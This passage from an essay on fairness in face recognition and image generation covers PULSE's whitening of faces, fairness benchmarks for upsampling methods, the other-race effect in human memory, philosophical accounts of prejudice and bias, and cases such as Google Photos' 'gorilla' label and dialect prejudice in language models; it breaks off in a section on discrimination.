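People often object that stereotyping fails to treat a person as an individual. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) calls this objection "disarmingly slippery" and considers four possible meanings, including relying on inaccurate generalisations about a group. On that reading, the objection would not apply to a guess based on accurate statistics, even if the guess was wrong about the person.

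### Guessing from a blurred photograph

Suppose that 90% of the faces in a training set come from group A and 10% from group B, and that a certain blurred image is twice as likely to come from a B face as from an A face. By Bayes' rule, which combines the group shares with the evidence in the picture, the probability that the person belongs to B is

P(B) = (0.10 × 2) ÷ (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 18%

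A remains the better guess even though the image fits B better, because group A is so much larger. The image would have to be more than nine times as likely to occur in B as in A to change that. If both groups had equal shares of the training set, the same image would give B a probability of 67%.

A system that always gives the likeliest answer turns a probability of 82% into a certainty. To see who bears the errors, take 99,000 people from A and 11,000 from B, and let 10% of the A faces and 20% of the B faces produce such an image. That makes 9,900 images of A and 2,200 of B:

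| How the system answers | Errors on A | Errors on B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer after 90/10 training (always A) | 0 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Random answer, A with probability 82% and B with 18% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Likeliest answer after equal training (always B) | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

Always answering A makes the fewest errors, so a developer who aims only for accuracy will choose this majority default, and every error will fall on the minority. Training on equal shares moves all the errors to the majority and, in this population, makes 4.5 times as many. Random answers produce the same number of errors in each group, but they are wrong about 82% of the B faces and 18% of the A faces.

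### PULSE and the photograph of Barack Obama

The best-known case of such guessing is a program from Duke University that turns a blurred face into a sharp one. As Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, explain, the program does not recover the original face, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred image. At its largest scale, it produces 4,096 pixels for every pixel it receives. It invents a face that fits, as follows:

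1. Pick a random starting point among the lists of numbers that StyleGAN, a face generator trained on photographs from the website Flickr, can turn into a face.
2. Generate the face, shrink it and measure how far it differs from the blurred input.
3. Adjust the numbers to reduce the difference, staying within the region that gives realistic faces.
4. After 100 such steps, return the face if its shrunken version matches closely enough.

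On 20 June 2020, a Twitter user posted an image of a white man that the program had produced from a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama. VentureBeat reported that the program also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave white features to Asian women.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photographs, writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." According to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2020), LeCun then denied having said that data were the *only* cause and listed five: the data, the features, the network's architecture, the training objective and the way people deploy the system. But he still held that data were the main source of bias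 in modern systems, which learn their own features, and that equalising the categories during training was the most efficient remedy.

Other researchers disputed this. Maxim Raginsky pointed out that what a network learns depends on its data, architecture, training method and loss together, and saw no reason for bias to be different. Charles Isbell objected that blaming data lets designers avoid examining their own assumptions. People also argued about LeCun's conduct. Critics thought he had lectured a Black woman on her own specialty and told her to be less emotional, while others thought he had argued politely and in good faith. Synced (2020) reported that LeCun then announced he was leaving Twitter.

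LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. He was explaining why one network produced white faces, while she was talking about harms, which also depend on what a system is for and who its mistakes affect. Experiments can test his explanation but can't settle how much of the harm comes from data.

In tests added to the paper, Menon and colleagues ran the program on 100 faces from each group in the racially balanced FairFace dataset to see whether it failed to find a match more often for people of colour. It found one for 79.2% of Black faces and 83.4% of white faces, but the rates for Indian faces (87.4%) and Latino faces (90.2%) were higher than for white faces, so failed searches could not explain the pattern. Widening the search region or starting from more random points made no apparent difference. They concluded that the bias came from StyleGAN, citing an analysis in which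 72.6% of its faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian.

The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. He used the same StyleGAN and the same pixelated photo of Obama but a different search, and got more varied faces, including more that did not look white. If the report is right, the generator could produce suitable faces that PULSE tended to miss, though a handful of pictures isn't enough to tell how often.

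### Same data, different method

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, separated the effect of the data from that of the search method by using cats and dogs, whose group membership nobody disputes. They trained one generator on 20% cats and another on 80% cats. They then reconstructed animals from 8-by-8-pixel images with both PULSE and posterior sampling, which draws an answer at random in proportion to its probability, as in the middle row of the table of A and B faces.

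| Training set | Method | Cats rebuilt as dogs | Dogs rebuilt as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

Swapping the shares of cats and dogs reversed PULSE's errors, consistent with LeCun's remark about Senegal. But changing the method while keeping the same data also made a large difference. With 20% cats, sampling turned 31 fewer cats into dogs than PULSE did, but 49 more dogs into cats, so it made slightly more errors overall. When the input was a single pixel, sampling turned 102 cats into dogs and 106 dogs into cats. Guessing "dog" 80% of the time and "cat" 20% of the time would give 100 of each error.

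Sampling cannot make the error rates equal while one group is larger. If the output has the same shares of A and B as the input, every A face rebuilt as B must be offset by a B face rebuilt as A. With nine times as many A faces, B's error rate is then nine times A's. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method gives both proportional output and equal error rates when a majority group exists and the images can be confused. For two groups, sampling from a generator trained on equal shares equalises the error rates, but the output over-represents the minority.

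Whether the rates are equal also depends on how people define the groups. Rebuilding a South Asian face as an East Asian one counts as correct if the group is "Asian" and as an error if the two groups are separate. Jalal and colleagues show that no method can equalise the rates under both groupings unless South Asian and East Asian faces can always be told apart in the images.

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, repeated the comparison on human faces. They trained five methods on FairFace and on a subset of it that was more than 80% white. They then tested them on 200 faces from each racial group, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. A classifier judged how often the rebuilt face belonged to a different race from the original:

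| Method | Trained on the mostly white set | Trained on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| The same, adapted for fairness | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM, a diffusion model | 68% | 36% |

The choice of training set greatly affected DDRM but barely affected posterior sampling. The balanced set improved every fairness score, but all five methods still failed the statistical tests for equal treatment. Some of the improvement may come from the balanced set's size, since it had about 87,000 pictures, compared with 20,000 in the other set.

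Laszkiewicz and colleagues also tested three of the methods on images of 4 by 4 pixels, made by averaging many faces, which should contain almost no information about race. After training on the mostly white set, the methods produced almost only white faces. After balanced training, DDRM and posterior sampling produced fairly even shares of each group, except that Black faces remained rare. PULSE produced no white faces and almost only Southeast Asian and Latino ones, a skew that the equal group shares in the training data cannot explain. LeCun was therefore right that skewed data can make a system produce white faces, but balancing the data is not enough to fix the problem, and for some methods it is not even the most effective remedy.

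### Default faces in image generators

An image generator working from a written request has no original face to match, so its defaults determine even more of the result. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) measured the neutral faces that eight Western and Chinese image generators produce. Proteus, SANA and Kolors made white faces more than 80–90% of the time, although white people make up about 11% of the world's population. Only Kolors and Wan2.1 came close to equal numbers of women and men, and all eight favoured young adults. Kolors comes from the Chinese company Kuaishou, so a developer's country does not reliably predict a generator's default face.

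The world's population is only one possible standard of comparison, and a generator for Norwegian advertisements might reasonably use another. But when a user anywhere asks for "a person" and gets a white face nine times in ten, the result is a guess about whom they meant.

Defaults can also override a picture that shows the person clearly. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested three programs that edit an existing portrait and counted how often the person's apparent race changed:

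| Person in the portrait | Qwen | Step1X | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

The editor receives the whole face, so missing information can't explain these changes as it might explain PULSE's. In the FLUX tests, adding prompts about the person's features considerably reduced the changes for Black and Indian people but barely affected white people, whose results had little room for improvement. *FLUID* (2025), a method that disguises faces to protect privacy, has a similar flaw. Its generator was trained on celebrity photographs, and it sometimes gives white features to minority faces and adult features to babies.

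### When a system exaggerates its data

In the example of A and B faces, a training set that was 90% A led to answers that were 100% A. Researchers call this bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, 2017) measured it using photographs labelled with an activity and the people taking part. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures but 16% of those in the system's answers about new pictures. Requiring the answers as a whole to stay close to the training proportions removed more than 40% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the rule for choosing answers caused much of the amplification.

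A system does not always amplify the bias in its training data. For *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Melissa Hall and colleagues built artificial image tasks in which they could set the bias exactly. Amplification varied with the size of the network, the amount of training data, the network's overconfidence and the stage of training. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the thing the system had to label. If a picture clearly shows a woman but not what she is holding, the system can label the object "spatula" or "screwdriver" according to which appeared more often with women in the training data.

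A system can also amplify bias when it learns from its own guesses. When Dong and colleagues retrained their gender classifier on its own guesses about Black faces, accuracy rose from 97.9% to 99.1% for men and fell from 48.6% to 43.7% for women. Retraining it instead on equal numbers of faces it had guessed to be men and women raised accuracy for women to 52.1%.

### What gender classifiers look at

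A gender classifier has to rely on visible features that are more common in one sex, including some that people choose. Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues (2018) looked for the features behind the *Gender Shades* gap in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Altering the skin tone in a photograph had little effect on the labels, and cropping out the hair did not remove the gap. The evidence pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks. Make-up on the lips and eyes was a strong cue for "female", so a woman without it is more likely to get the wrong label.

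Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) found a different result about hair in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*. They generated sets of artificial faces that differed in one attribute at a time and had people judge each face. Hair length, facial hair and age affected the classifiers' errors, but skin colour did not have the effect that comparisons of ordinary photographs had suggested.

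The two findings are compatible because a classifier could rely on hair for everybody without hair causing the gap between darker and lighter women. Cropping tests whether hair explains that gap, while lengthening the hair tests whether it affects the label at all. Both studies are evidence against the idea that these classifiers simply fail on dark skin.

### A representative dataset and a balanced one

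Suppose that 88% of a country's nurses are women and that a training set of nurses has the same share. If a photograph shows a nurse in a mask and cap, with nothing to indicate gender, a system that must choose a label will always choose "woman". The dataset is representative and the generalisation is true, yet every male nurse in such a picture gets the wrong label. This may not be a stereotype under Blum's definition, because the system relied on nothing false, but under Phelps's model it is clearly a case of judging an individual by the group.

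Collecting more pictures of nurses in the same proportions would not help. The developer could have the system return "unknown" unless the probability passed some level, say 95%, but this would leave many pictures unlabelled. It is often more useful to ask whether anyone needs the label.

Now take a balanced set of 5,000 women and 5,000 men, in which 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair:

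| | Women | Men | Likeliest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 4,000 | 500 | woman (89%) |
| Short hair | 1,000 | 4,500 | man (82%) |

A classifier that used only hair would classify 85% of these people correctly and misclassify every long-haired man and short-haired woman. In a group where 60% of women have short hair, it would misclassify all of those short-haired women as men. Having equal numbers of women and men in the dataset doesn't prevent this, because most of the women in it have long hair and most of the men have short hair.

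The developer could balance the four cells of the table instead, so that hair no longer predicted gender. Make-up, clothing and background might still predict it, and nobody can list every such cue in advance. Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2019) found this problem in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They balanced photographs of everyday scenes so that each object or activity appeared equally often with women and with men, but the trained models still linked the labels to gender about as strongly as before.

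## Whether a system can be prejudiced

Even in people, poor recognition of a group's faces isn't reliably associated with hostility to the group. Still, people often suspect prejudice when someone keeps confusing members of a minority with each other or judges them by their group, and they may be tempted to say the same of a system that makes these mistakes.

### The other-race effect

Most people recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races. Psychologists call this the other-race effect, and it can lead to wrongful convictions. In 1971, five white eyewitnesses in Florida identified five Black men as members of a gang that had killed a man during a robbery. No forensic evidence from the scene linked the five men to the crime, but the prosecution argued that the word of unprejudiced witnesses was the best possible evidence. Two of the men had been convicted by the time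 defence investigators found the real robbers. Meissner and Brigham (2001) recount the case in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* and add that the court refused to hear a psychologist testify about the effect, partly because so little research existed.

Their own paper pools the research that followed, 39 articles with nearly 5,000 participants. In most of the experiments, people studied a series of faces and then had to pick them out from a mixture of old and new ones. The odds of correctly recognising an old face were 1.4 times as high for faces of the participant's own race, and the odds of wrongly calling a new face old were 1.56 times as high for faces of another race. Participants also needed less familiarity to call an other-race face old, much as if an operator had lowered the threshold for one group.

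*Three-level meta-analysis of the other-race bias in facial identification* (2022) covers 159 articles and again finds a moderate, robust effect. However, Zhou, Burton and Jenkins found in *Two Factors in Face Recognition* (2021) that familiarity with a face affected people's accuracy several times as much as sharing its race.

Early researchers suspected that prejudiced people would make less effort to tell members of other races apart. Meissner and Brigham examined 14 samples of people whose racial attitudes and memory for other-race faces had both been measured, and found that prejudiced participants were no worse than others at recognising other-race faces. The average correlation between the two measures was −0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.06.

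Attitudes could still matter indirectly, because people with more positive attitudes reported more contact with other races (a correlation of 0.36) and people with more contact recognised other-race faces slightly better (0.13). Multiplying the two correlations gives a rough estimate of about 0.05 for the indirect effect, which would account for some 0.2% of the differences between people. The confidence interval does not rule out an effect that small. Some participants may also have hidden their real attitudes, which would weaken any correlation.

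### Experience or motivation

If ill will doesn't explain the other-race effect, the obvious alternative is experience, which is also the explanation that most resembles a skewed training set. The strongest evidence comes from *Reversibility of the other-race effect in face recognition during childhood* (Sangrigoli and colleagues, 2005), a study of adults of Korean origin whom white European families had adopted between the ages of 3 and 9. The adoptees were worse at recognising Asian faces than white ones, which hostility explains poorly because the Asian faces were like their own. A French comparison group showed the same pattern, and a group of Koreans showed the opposite.

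De Heering (2010) later found a weaker change in children aged 6 to 14 whom white families in Western Europe had adopted from Asia before they were about two. The children recognized Asian and white faces about equally well, so the effect had disappeared but not reversed. They had spent fewer years in Europe than Sangrigoli's adults, which may explain the difference.

Contact later in life seems to do much less. Meissner and Brigham found that self-reported contact accounted for only about 2% of the differences between participants. Stelter (2023) found no relation between the effect and objective measures of exposure in six studies with 2,660 people. *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society* (Wong, Stephen and Keeble, 2020) found the effect even among Malaysians, who grow up around several ethnic groups, when photographs showed only the inner part of the face, but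 not when hairlines and face outlines were visible. *A critical period for faces* may reconcile these results with the adoption studies, since it found that contact in childhood improved recognition of other-race faces but contact in adulthood did not.

The rival account puts more weight on how people classify a face. Once they see someone as an outsider, they stop looking for the details that make that person an individual. In an experiment by Bernstein, Young and Hugenberg (2007), white American students studied white faces labelled as students at their own university or a different one. They remembered the supposed fellow students better, although they could not have had more experience with one set of faces than the other. When Hugenberg, Miller and Claypool (2007) told white participants about the other-race effect and asked them to look for what distinguished each other-race face, the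 effect disappeared. *Can anxiety and race interact to influence face-recognition accuracy?*, a literature review, reports a similar own-group effect for gender, though only in women.

Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, argue against this account. If people used different mental processes for the two kinds of face, skill with one should be only weakly related to skill with the other. In their tests, the two were highly correlated. The result makes separate processes unlikely, but it does not rule out motivation. If everyone paid less attention to other-race faces by about the same amount, scores on those faces would fall without changing the correlation.

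On either account, a witness may be unable to tell two strangers apart without bearing them any ill will. Ill will also doesn't guarantee poor recognition, since a bigot who grew up among the people he hates may recognise every one of them. Inattention is a less innocent explanation than inexperience, because people can be at fault for not bothering to look, but it is still different from hatred.

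### What counts as prejudice

The best-known definition comes from the psychologist Gordon Allport, whose *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) describes ethnic prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization", directed at a group or at someone as a member of it. A face recognition system has no antipathy, but it arguably meets the other two parts of the definition. If its features fail to distinguish between West African strangers, it has generalised badly from its training set. It is also inflexible, since the mistakes it makes in use don't change it.

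Many psychologists now consider antipathy too narrow a definition of prejudice. Peter Glick and Susan Fiske (1996) described "benevolent sexism", in which a man likes women, thinks they need his protection, and therefore keeps them out of demanding jobs. If this counts as prejudice, then prejudice doesn't require hostility, though it still requires an attitude toward the group.

The philosopher Endre Begby questions whether prejudice must be irrational. According to *Prejudice*, McKenna's review of Begby's 2021 book of the same name, Begby treats prejudices as negatively charged stereotypes about a group, which are usually false but which a person can still have good grounds to believe. In Begby's example, a boy sees that most of the students in his maths class are boys, and his teachers keep telling him that boys are better at maths. He may be justified in believing them. If the teachers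 also tell him not to trust anyone who denies it, he may even be justified in dismissing the evidence against it.

In *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a Cardiff University blog post about the book, Begby separates blame from responsibility. A person who had no way of knowing better may not deserve blame for a prejudiced belief, but can still owe something to the people it harmed. The victims shouldn't have to prove that whoever discriminated against them was a bad person.

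McKenna agrees with much of this but points out that it depends on a contested theory of justification, on which a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Other philosophers care more about whether a way of forming beliefs leads to the truth, and they would find something wrong with Jonny's beliefs about girls however good his evidence looked to him. McKenna also notes that Begby shows only that prejudiced beliefs could be justified under certain conditions, not how often they are. Vinten (2025) observes that Begby's central claims are about how to define prejudice, so surveys of prejudiced people could not settle them.

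Like Jonny, a network trained on a skewed dataset may have learned as well as anything could from bad examples. On Begby's account, its errors could still be prejudiced, but Allport's definition might exclude them because it requires a "faulty" generalization. Unlike Jonny, who holds a belief about girls, a face recognition network holds no beliefs about anyone. Someone also chose the network's examples, and a developer who could have looked for more varied faces is not in the same position as a schoolboy who trusts his teachers.

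### The argument from missing attitudes

The case for calling no such system prejudiced is short:

1. Prejudice requires an attitude towards a group, such as dislike, contempt or a demeaning belief.
2. A face recognition system has no attitudes.
3. Therefore a face recognition system is not prejudiced.

If the premises are true, the system is not prejudiced. But it could still be unfair, its errors could still cause harm, and the people who built and bought it could still be prejudiced.

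One objection to the first premise is that people call laws and hiring rules prejudiced, although these have no attitudes either. This usually seems to be shorthand. A law that bars an ethnic group from owning land is prejudiced because it expresses the contempt of the people who passed it. If a printing error had produced the same words, most people would call the law unjust but not prejudiced. A false match that nobody intended is more like the printing error.

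A stronger objection comes from Begby's discussion of social scripts. People may act out a prejudice that hardly any of them believes, because others expect it and punish those who don't conform. A shopkeeper might refuse to serve members of a minority only for fear of losing customers. The shopkeeper then behaves in a prejudiced way without holding a prejudiced belief, so prejudiced behaviour does not always require a prejudiced attitude in the agent. But somebody's attitude, real or imagined, still explains what the shopkeeper does. The philosopher Jorge Garcia (1996) widens the premise in another way, by counting disregard for a racial group as racism alongside hatred. Disregard is perhaps the most plausible charge against a company that never tested its product on Black women, but that charge applies to the company rather than the system.

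The second premise depends on what an attitude is. If an attitude requires feeling, there is no good reason to think that software for comparing passport photographs has one. Some philosophers instead treat attitudes as dispositions, so that despising a group means tending to act, speak and reason about it in certain ways. On this view a machine could in principle have attitudes, but a border gate still would not. A person who despises a group tends to avoid its members, believe bad news about them and resent their success. The gate's software has none of these tendencies, since it only takes in two photographs and returns a number. Another program may be able to work out someone's race from the software's embedding of their face, but that does not mean the software has an opinion of the group.

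So the argument holds for ordinary face recognition under any definition of prejudice as an attitude. It is weaker for a language model, which can describe groups, compare them and recommend how to treat their members. Whether such a model has beliefs is disputed, and the answer may depend as much on the definition of belief as on the model.

### Johnson: the same bias in minds and machines

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson thinks that attention to attitudes hides most of the problem. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines a woman called Mary whose applications to study mathematics fail in three places:

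- Mr. T rejects her because he believes, and has written in several books, that women are worse at logic.
- Ms. O sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary "just seems" less suitable, for reasons that would not survive scrutiny.
- MatGPT, a program, rejects her because it learned from past students who succeeded in mathematics, most of whom were men.

The three work differently inside, but each goes from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. Johnson defines a bias as whatever leads from one to the other. Evidence almost always fits more than one conclusion, so any mind or machine that learns needs something to favour one of them. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, and uses this to decide whether a shaded circle bulges outward or inward. This assumption is a useful bias in Johnson's sense. The "functional"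 account is neutral about value, so a separate theory is needed to explain what makes some biases bad.

Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, shows how a program can act on a stereotype that it doesn't store. The example uses a simple method known as nearest neighbours:

1. Place a number of people on a line by age, each with the label "good with computers" or "bad with computers".
2. Put a new person on the line at the right age.
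3. Find the five people nearest to that point.
4. Give the new person whichever label most of the five have.

If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will label nearly every older newcomer as bad with computers. Its code measures distances and counts votes, and no line of it mentions a stereotype about old people. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit" and argues that people can have them too. A colleague who keeps offering to help elderly Jan join a video call, while sincerely denying that old people are bad with computers, may have no hidden belief that they are. Her offers could come from how she compares Jan with people she has met.

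This matters for the argument from missing attitudes because, if Johnson is right, some of what people call prejudice in each other doesn't consist of an attitude either. A defender of the argument can reply that Ms. O is biased without being prejudiced, and keep the word "prejudice" for Mr. T. Johnson could accept this, since the functional account is a theory of bias. Johnson objects that theorists have treated Mr. T as the model for every case, when he is the easiest to recognise and may not be typical.

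The drawback of this account is that every network that learns is biased, even one with equal error rates for every group, because a network cannot learn without favouring some conclusions over others. Calling a face recognition system biased in this sense is therefore not enough to show whether anyone should object to it.

### Kelly: bias as departure from a norm

On Thomas Kelly's account, calling a system biased can be a criticism even if the system has no attitudes. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Kelly describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A referee who favours the home side departs from a norm of impartiality. A loaded coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, though calling it biased does not criticise it. Neither case requires an attitude, so a face recognition system can also be biased. A system that falsely matches West Africans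 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans departs systematically from the norm that it should serve travellers equally well.

This account explains why people argue about bias even when they agree on the numbers. At a threshold of 0.9, the Cognitec software that British police use made no false matches but missed Black people more often than Asian people. Someone who cares only about false matches will call the software unbiased at that setting, while someone who cares about missed matches won't, because they disagree about which norm applies.

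A review of Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that its account of bias is too broad. Someone who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from a standard, but is incompetent rather than biased. The same is true of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and applies it wrongly to both teams. Kelly admits that such cases count against the account, but replies that it aims to capture what is important about bias, not to match every ordinary use of the word. The objection suggests distinguishing face recognition software that misses 5% of matches in every group, which is inaccurate, from software that misses 1% in one group and 9% in another, which treats like cases differently. Kelly gives that kind of asymmetry a central place in the account.

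Kelly and Johnson also disagree about where bias comes from. Johnson sees it as a response to evidence that fits several conclusions. Kelly argues in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical biases are not best understood this way. For example, a judge might acquit a cousin despite overwhelming proof of guilt. Face processing seems to include both kinds of bias. PULSE's guesses from blurred photographs suit Johnson's account. A false match between two sharp photographs suits it less well, because the pictures contain enough detail to tell the people apart. Johnson could answer that the evidence was insufficient earlier, in training, because a handful of minority faces did not settle which features the network should keep.

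The meaning of "bias" is disputed. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against the idea that the word has a separate sense that implies no criticism. If that is right, engineers who call a gap in error rates "demographic bias" but say they intend no moral judgment are using the wrong word. Replacing it would be inconvenient because the usage is well established and the gap would need another name.

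### Friedman, Nissenbaum and institutional racism

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair, so they did not count a random fault that harms someone, or a systematic error that treats nobody unfairly. A network that had a large gap in error rates but never left the laboratory would not be biased in their sense, though it would be in Kelly's.

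They sorted biases by origin, and all three of their kinds can occur in face recognition:

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example with faces |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting | Attitudes and practices that existed before the system | A training set of celebrities repeats the choices of film studios and newspapers about whom to make famous |
| Technical | Limits of the equipment or the method | A camera with too little light underexposes dark skin |
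| Emergent | A change or mismatch in how people use the system | An airport in Lagos installs software that a company developed for an office in Osaka |

Preexisting bias is the only kind that must have prejudice in its history, and that prejudice may have been held by people who had never heard of face recognition. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M used fame as the cut-off for inclusion, and they need not have disliked anyone they left out.

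Theories of institutional racism also look beyond individual attitudes, but they put the fault in organisations. Stokely Carmichael and Charles Hamilton introduced the term in *Black Power* (1967). They contrasted white terrorists' bombing of a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, with the lack of food, shelter and medical care that killed hundreds of Black babies there every year. In Britain, the 1999 Macpherson report on the police investigation of Stephen Lawrence's murder defined institutional racism as an organisation's collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. Its causes, according to the report, include "unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness and racist stereotyping".

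On this view, the question is how an organisation came to sell or use a face recognition system. Perhaps the collectors downloaded whatever images were easy to find, the engineers reported average accuracy, the managers saw no complaints, and the customer accepted the default threshold. Each can truthfully deny ill will, but the organisation still failed a group of people in a way that it could have discovered by testing.

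Critics worry that the term "institutional racism" is too loose. When Louise Casey's review found London's Metropolitan Police institutionally racist in 2023, the force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, accepted the findings but would not use the word "institutional", calling it ambiguous. The criticism has some merit, since nobody can tell from an unequal outcome alone which part of an organisation went wrong. But the Macpherson definition also requires a failure to provide a proper service, which an investigator can look for in test reports, purchasing decisions and responses to complaints.

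### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about Mr. T, whom everyone would call both biased and prejudiced. They disagree more about the following systems. The verdicts in the table are applications of each definition, since most of these writers did not discuss the cases themselves:

| Case | Hostile attitude (Allport) | Negative stereotype (Begby) | Inference from group to trait (Johnson) | Departure from a norm (Kelly) | Systematic and unfair (Friedman and Nissenbaum) |
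|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor that misses dark skin | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if it denies people something that matters |
| "Gorilla" label | No | Not in the software | Arguably | Yes, if repeated | Yes, if repeated |
| Detector for one ethnic group | In the people behind it | In the rule that raises the alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that judges dialect | Only if models can have attitudes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, once people use it for decisions |

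In 2017, the technology worker Chukwuemeka Afigbo posted a video of an automatic soap dispenser that released soap for a white hand but not for a dark one, until the dark hand held a white paper towel. Such dispensers typically shine a light and release soap when enough light reflects back. This one's threshold was presumably set too high for darker skin, which reflects less light. A fixed threshold doesn't require machine learning, so there may have been no training data involved.

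The same kind of fault is far more serious in a pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared readings with laboratory tests of blood from an artery. When the device gave a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Neither device holds a stereotype, so calling them prejudiced seems plainly wrong. But the oximeter is just as plainly biased on most of the accounts that don't require an attitude. Johnson's definition of social bias is harder to apply, because the oximeter's readings involve no inference about what Black people are like.

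In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. When *Wired* tested the service in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still returned nothing, so Google had apparently stopped the insult without making the software reliable enough to use those words. Johnson cites the service's labelling errors as a case where there is reason to think nobody wrote a bias into the code.

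A Google engineer said at the time that the software had previously labelled people of all races as dogs. If it had made the two mistakes equally often, the error rates would have been the same across groups. The mistakes would still not have been equally bad, because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries and the label repeats that insult whether or not anyone means it. The wrong lies in what the label means to the people who see it. Researchers who look for prejudice as an attitude in the software miss this, and so do those who measure bias only by counting errors. Kelly's account can cover it only with an added norm against demeaning people.

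In December 2020, the surveillance research group IPVM and *The Washington Post* reported on an internal Huawei document about a 2018 test of Megvii's face recognition software. One of the functions that passed was a "Uyghur alarm", which could alert the police when a camera identified a member of the mostly Muslim minority that China has detained in large numbers. Huawei said this was only a test and the function had not been used in the real world. Megvii said its systems were not designed to target ethnic groups.

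More Uyghur faces in the training data would make such a system more accurate and therefore more dangerous, whereas the usual complaint is that too few minority faces cause errors. The software can do this harm without having an attitude, just as a list of names can. If prejudice is an attitude, it belongs to whoever decided that being Uyghur was grounds for an alarm. The case also shows that recognising a group accurately can serve hostility towards it. Meissner and Brigham mention studies from the 1940s and 1950s in which more prejudiced people were often better at telling who was Jewish, although later researchers attributed much of this to a readiness to label more faces as Jewish.

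Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of short texts, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and prompted them to describe each writer. The texts did not mention race. The models associated the African American English texts with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and these associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in people since the 1930s. When the researchers asked explicitly about Black people, the same models gave much more positive descriptions.

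The models also made harsher decisions about speakers of African American English. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of speakers of the standard dialect. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more polite and helpful, had reduced the open stereotypes but not the hidden ones.

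Bui and colleagues (2025) found similar associations for speakers of seven German dialects, in newer models. However, the models were more negative when the speakers were explicitly described as dialect speakers than when the text was simply written in dialect, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues had found for race. One possible reason is that developers train models to be careful about Black people but give little thought to speakers of German dialects.

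Of the cases here, this one comes closest to prejudice in a person. The models link a group to demeaning traits across many questions and treat its members worse, while giving the approved answer when asked directly, rather like Ms. O. A border gate that confuses two strangers shows no comparable pattern. On Johnson's account, the models have a truly implicit social bias. On Begby's, the bias looks like a negatively charged stereotype that they picked up from a bad information environment. Whether Allport would have called it prejudice depends on whether a language model can feel antipathy or anything close enough to it, and tests of its answers can't settle that alone.

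## When a known error becomes discrimination

An organisation can discriminate without being prejudiced. The law in Britain, and in some cases in the United States, lets people challenge a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended harm. What the organisation knew still matters. An unnoticed gap in error rates is a defect in the software, but if managers learn of the gap and keep using the software, the gap is also their choice. British police chiefs made such a choice in October 2024 about the software that searches the Police National Database.

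### Intent, knowledge, negligence and unequal effect

People accuse the users of face recognition of discrimination in at least four situations:

- Someone intends a group to fare worse or picks it out for suspicion, as whoever wanted an alarm for Uyghur faces did.
- Someone has no such wish, but knows that the system makes more errors on a group and uses it anyway.
- Someone does not know about the errors, but would have found out by taking reasonable care.
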